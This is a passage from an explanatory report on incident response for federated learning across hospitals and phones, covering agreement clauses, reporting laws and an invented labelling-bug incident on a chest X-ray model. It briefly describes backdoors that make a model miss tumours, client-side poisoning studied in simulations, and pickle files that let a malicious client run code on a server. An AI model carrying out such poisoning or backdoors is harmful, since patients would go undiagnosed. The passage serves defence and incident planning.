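The other members need enough information to protect themselves. Naming the product and version at fault lets them check their own systems, and there is usually no need to name the hospitals that use it. Phone owners need a different message. If malware came pre-installed on a phone, its owner is a victim, and a notice saying that the phone attacked the model would only cause alarm. A more helpful notice would explain how to remove the malware and whether it exposed any private data.

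### Recovery and lessons

An organisation can restore an ordinary server from its own backups, but a federation's operator needs the hospitals' computers, staff and corrected data to repeat training rounds. The plan should set the minimum number of members needed for a restart and identify those that hold rare data, such as the only children's scans. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends approval from leadership at key stages of recovery. Waiting for 20 hospital boards would take too long, so the members should delegate approval in advance to a small group that includes a clinician.

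The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests a review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share many lessons as soon as they find them, without waiting for full recovery. A federation can do both by sending an early technical warning and a fuller report later. The affected members and the operator should get the full report, while the other members get a version that describes the fault and the fix. Removing names from the shared version offers limited protection in a group of 20, because members may know who uses which supplier. The affected hospitals should therefore read that version before it goes out.

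### Who does what

The Coalition for Secure AI offers a sample table of responsibilities, in which the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and engineers carry it out. All the roles in it belong to one organisation. The framework separately divides duties between those who provide an AI system and those who use it, but a hospital in a federation does both. A federation could divide the work as follows:

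| Role | Hospitals | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Leads the response, pauses rounds, keeps the shared models, and tells members what to preserve | Does the same, and also investigates on the owners' behalf, using test devices |
| Clients | Each hospital preserves its records, checks its data and replaces the model in its own systems | Owners have no duties, though volunteers may help |
| Software supplier | Warns every affected member on the same day, shares its build records and supplies a fix | The phone maker or software supplier fixes its part, and the operator updates the app |
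| Regulator liaison | One person at the operator works with a privacy officer at each hospital, since each hospital may have to report separately | One team at the operator works out the duties for every country with affected users |

### Clauses for a consortium agreement

Hospitals can refuse to follow a plan that they never agreed to. Nelson and colleagues say that a contract with a service provider should define information flows, coordination and the authority to act. A consortium needs the same among its members, and its agreement should cover at least these points:

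- **Scope.** Incidents include honest faults, and the agreement defines them by their effect on the model.
- **Warning time.** A member tells the operator within four hours of suspecting a problem with its data, software or passwords, and the operator has the same limit for warning members.
- **Powers.** The agreement names who may pause training or suspend a member, for how long, and how the member can appeal.
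- **Evidence.** Each party keeps listed records for a fixed period. Inspectors see patient data only on the hospital's premises.
- **Suppliers.** Members put matching duties into their own supply contracts, including notice before updates, same-day fault reports and a contact at weekends.
- **Honest reporting.** A member that promptly reports its own mistake faces no penalty for the mistake, but hiding one is grounds for expulsion.
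- **Legal reports.** The parties agree who is legally responsible for each use of the data, who files each report and who takes over if that person is unavailable.
- **Confidentiality.** The operator may name an affected member to others only under stated conditions.
- **Repair.** Each member promises a minimum amount of staff and computing time, and the agreement says who pays.
- **Exercises.** Members consent to a defined set of tests and take part in rehearsals.
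- **Departure.** A hospital that leaves keeps its records for the agreed period and replaces or deletes its copy of a faulty model.

The clause on honest reporting may matter most, because without it a hospital that finds wrong labels has a good reason to correct them without telling the federation.

### Which incidents the law makes reportable

The Coalition for Secure AI lists the main reporting laws but gives no deadlines. These are the rules most likely to affect a hospital federation:

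| Law | What triggers a report | Who reports, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, Articles 33 and 34 | A security failure that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The controller tells the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, and tells the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
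| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, Article 23 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others | Organisations under the directive, including many hospitals, send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health, involving a high-risk AI system | The provider, within 2 to 15 days |
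| HIPAA, the American health privacy law | A breach of unsecured health information | The hospital tells patients within 60 days of discovery, and tells the government in the same period if the breach affects 500 people or more |
| US state laws | Usually the exposure of listed types of personal information | Varies, as all 50 states have their own law |

Nelson and colleagues warn that new notification laws appear frequently, so a lawyer should recheck every limit before each exercise.

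Under proposed changes to EU data protection rules, organisations would have to notify the authority only of breaches serious enough that they must also notify the people affected, according to McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that member states agreed their position in October and want one reporting point in each country. Talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has agreed its own position. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reported in early November that no obligation had changed yet.

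Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of incident reporting under the AI Act for the uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model that reads scans would probably count as part of a medical device and get the later date. Article 73, which sets the reporting duty, has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't list it among the delayed provisions. Reporting starts later because the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the timetable postpones the rules that define them.

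According to the law firm Jones Walker, the reporting deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the type and severity of the incident. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* says that an organisation using the system takes on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, which includes getting no answer within 24 hours. Once the rules apply, a hospital could therefore have to report an incident itself if the operator's office is closed for the weekend.

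For now, these laws leave a gap. The GDPR covers only breaches of personal data, whereas the Coalition for Secure AI also describes attacks on a model's integrity as breaches, even when the effect is indirect. A backdoor can make a model miss tumours without exposing or altering anyone's record. Such an attack might not be reportable under any of the laws in the table unless it seriously disrupts a hospital or causes considerable harm, although separate rules for medical devices may apply. The federation's own agreement therefore needs to require members to warn one another.

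### Who reports a leak from an update

The GDPR requires the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data, to report a personal data breach. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

Suppose a thief copies updates stored on the server and recovers a patient's record from one. If the operator is a processor, it tells the hospital, and the hospital reports the breach. If the operator and the hospitals jointly decide how to use the data, they are joint controllers and need an arrangement specifying who reports the breach. In a phone federation, the company that runs the training will usually be the controller, because it decides how the training works.

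Leaks between members are harder to handle. Shrikanth and colleagues showed that one client can recover other clients' sentences from an average. If hospital B finds such a sentence, secure aggregation may prevent anyone from telling which hospital's patient it describes. Sending the sentence to every member would spread the private information further. The members could instead run a program that compares a keyed fingerprint of the sentence with fingerprints of their own records. The hospital whose records match would normally be the one to report, and its 72 hours would begin when it learns of the match.

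All this assumes that an update contains personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which depends on whether someone could identify a person. An update trained on one patient's data may meet that definition, while an average of updates from thousands of phones may not. If the operator tried to reconstruct training data from its own updates, the results would help its lawyers decide.

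### Flaws in the training software

A security flaw in shared training software can affect every member at once. Shao and colleagues' catalogue of bugs doesn't show how many an attacker could exploit, but an operator should expect to patch the software.

Some flaws would let a client attack the server. For example, many Python programs save objects in a format called pickle, which can hide code that runs when the file is opened. If a server opened pickle updates without restrictions, a malicious client could run code on it. The operator can fix this without the clients' help if the server already accepts a format that holds only numbers. Other flaws would let whoever controls the server attack the clients through the model or the training instructions. Then the operator should stop sending anything that could trigger the flaw until the clients have installed a fix.

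Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to obtain and analyse suppliers' security notices quickly. A federation's operator should monitor notices for the training software and that software's libraries, and know which clients run which versions. An operator that finds a flaw itself should warn members privately before publishing it, since attackers also read security notices.

Some phones will still have the flaw weeks after a fix comes out. The server can reject phones that run old versions, but each phone reports its own version, and an attacker can lie about it unless the operator uses device attestation. Rejecting old versions also excludes honest owners, perhaps mainly those with older phones. Excluding them is reasonable if outsiders can use the flaw to control what a phone sends, but not if a fix on the server is enough.

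Hospitals may need to test and approve new software before they install it. If the new version can't communicate with the old one, the group has to wait for the slowest hospital or continue without it. The operator can support both versions for a fixed period, such as 14 days for a serious flaw, and then pause uploads from any hospital that hasn't updated.

### An invented incident at three of twenty hospitals

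Twenty European hospitals train a model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and move urgent cases to the top of the radiologists' queue. The hospitals have equal weight, and the server runs a round every six hours, starting at midnight. Hospitals A, B and C use the same supplier's software to turn radiologists' written reports into training labels. They are 15% of the members but hold 60% of the X-rays from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to move.

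On Wednesday at 20:00, version 8.2 of the labelling software installs itself at all three. It labels every portable X-ray as normal, whatever the radiologist wrote. After ten rounds with these labels, the model catches 71% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays, down from 92%. It still catches 93% on other X-rays. Portable X-rays make up a tenth of the test cases, so the overall rate falls only from 92.9% to 90.8%. The release test allows a drop of three points, so the new model passes and goes into use at all 20 hospitals at 8:00 on Saturday.

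| Hour | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sat 10:00 | A radiologist at hospital K, which doesn't use the supplier, finds a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue and calls the operator. The support desk logs an ordinary error, for review on Monday. |
| 3 | Sat 13:00 | Two more hospitals call. The engineer on duty tests 400 portable X-rays of collapsed lungs. The new model catches 284 and the previous one 368. |
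| 4 | Sat 14:00 | The engineer wants to pause training and withdraw the model. Only the steering committee can approve this, and nobody answers the phone. |
| 9 | Sat 19:00 | The committee's chair agrees. Training stops after 12 bad rounds, and the hospitals return to the previous model. |
| 10 | Sat 20:00 | A detector flags hospital D, a children's hospital. The operator tells all the members that D may be compromised, and D's lawyers tell its staff to stop answering questions. |
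| 14 | Sun 0:00 | Tests of saved models show that the fault began after Wednesday's 18:00 round. The operator's inventory lists scanners but not labelling software, so staff have to ask every hospital what changed. |
| 26 | Sun 12:00 | The replies show that A, B and C installed version 8.2 that evening. Radiologists at A check 50 portable X-rays whose reports describe a collapsed lung. The software labelled all 50 as normal. |
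| 28 | Sun 14:00 | A and C copy their labels and logs. B reinstalls version 8.1, which overwrites both. |
| 30 | Sun 16:00 | The privacy officers at A, B and C ask who will notify the authorities. The operator had assumed that the hospitals would, and they had assumed that the operator would. |
| 47 | Mon 9:00 | The supplier's help desk opens. |
| 53 | Mon 15:00 | The supplier finds a programming mistake. Version 8.2 looks for the diagnosis under the wrong field name and treats the missing answer as "normal". |
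| 70 | Tue 8:00 | A, B and C send the authorities a preliminary report. |
| 80 | Tue 18:00 | Training restarts from Wednesday's 18:00 checkpoint. |
| 146 | Fri 12:00 | The last of the 12 repeated rounds runs. The model catches 92% of collapsed lungs on portable X-rays again. |

The faulty model was in use for 11 hours. If the hospitals together take ten portable X-rays of collapsed lungs an hour, it pushed about 23 more patients down the queue than the previous model would have. Radiologists still read every X-ray, so these patients waited longer but did get a diagnosis. If the support desk had forwarded the first call and the model had been withdrawn from the wards by 11:00, the number would have been about six.

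Deciding whether to notify was difficult because, on Sunday, nobody could rule out an intruder who had altered patients' labels. An honest labelling mistake was probably not a reportable breach, since nothing had leaked and the clinical records were intact. The 72-hour deadline would fall on Tuesday at 13:00 if counted from the engineer's test at hour 3, or on Wednesday at noon if counted from the label check at hour 26. The hospitals used the earlier deadline because the supplier was still checking who had access to its software. The GDPR allows a controller to send what it knows and add details later.

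The operator also had to decide whether to restart training without A, B and C. Excluding them would have removed 60% of the portable X-rays and might have weakened the model for the same patients. A safe model was back in use and waiting would do little harm, so the operator let the three hospitals correct their labels before training restarted and asked a radiologist at each one to check a sample.

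A rehearsal could have exposed each of the mistakes beforehand:

| Mistake | Rehearsal that would have exposed it |
|---|---|
| The release test looked only at the overall rate | Submit a model that fails on portable X-rays and see whether it passes |
| The support desk put off the first call | Make a scripted call on a Saturday |
| Only the committee could stop training | Hold an unannounced weekend drill on the test federation and time the decision |
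| The operator named hospital D without good evidence | Have the detector flag an innocent hospital, with the hospitals' lawyers taking part |
| Nobody knew who used the labelling software | Ask which members share a supplier and time the answer |
| Hospital B destroyed its evidence | Have every hospital copy its labels and logs before a practice repair |
| Nobody had agreed who would notify the authorities | Fill in a practice report against a running clock |
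| The supplier was unavailable until Monday | Call its emergency contact on a Sunday |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, along with practical drills. Involving all 20 hospitals each time would be expensive, but if a different five take part each quarter, every hospital practises once a year. Some of the cheapest tests, such as the Saturday call, need only the operator's staff.

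### Has anyone poisoned a real federation?

Bagdasaryan, Shejwalkar, Zhang and their colleagues all studied poisoning in simulated federations, so their results show only what an attacker could do. Of the five case studies in the Coalition for Secure AI's framework, four concern attacks on language models, document retrieval or agents, and the fifth is a data breach at the bank Capital One. None of these works documents a real attacker poisoning a deployed federation through its clients.

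The lack of a case in these sources is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. An operator that uses secure aggregation may notice that a model is bad without finding out why, and a company or hospital that does find out may prefer to keep the attack private. If the attack exposed no personal data, the law may not require anyone to report it.
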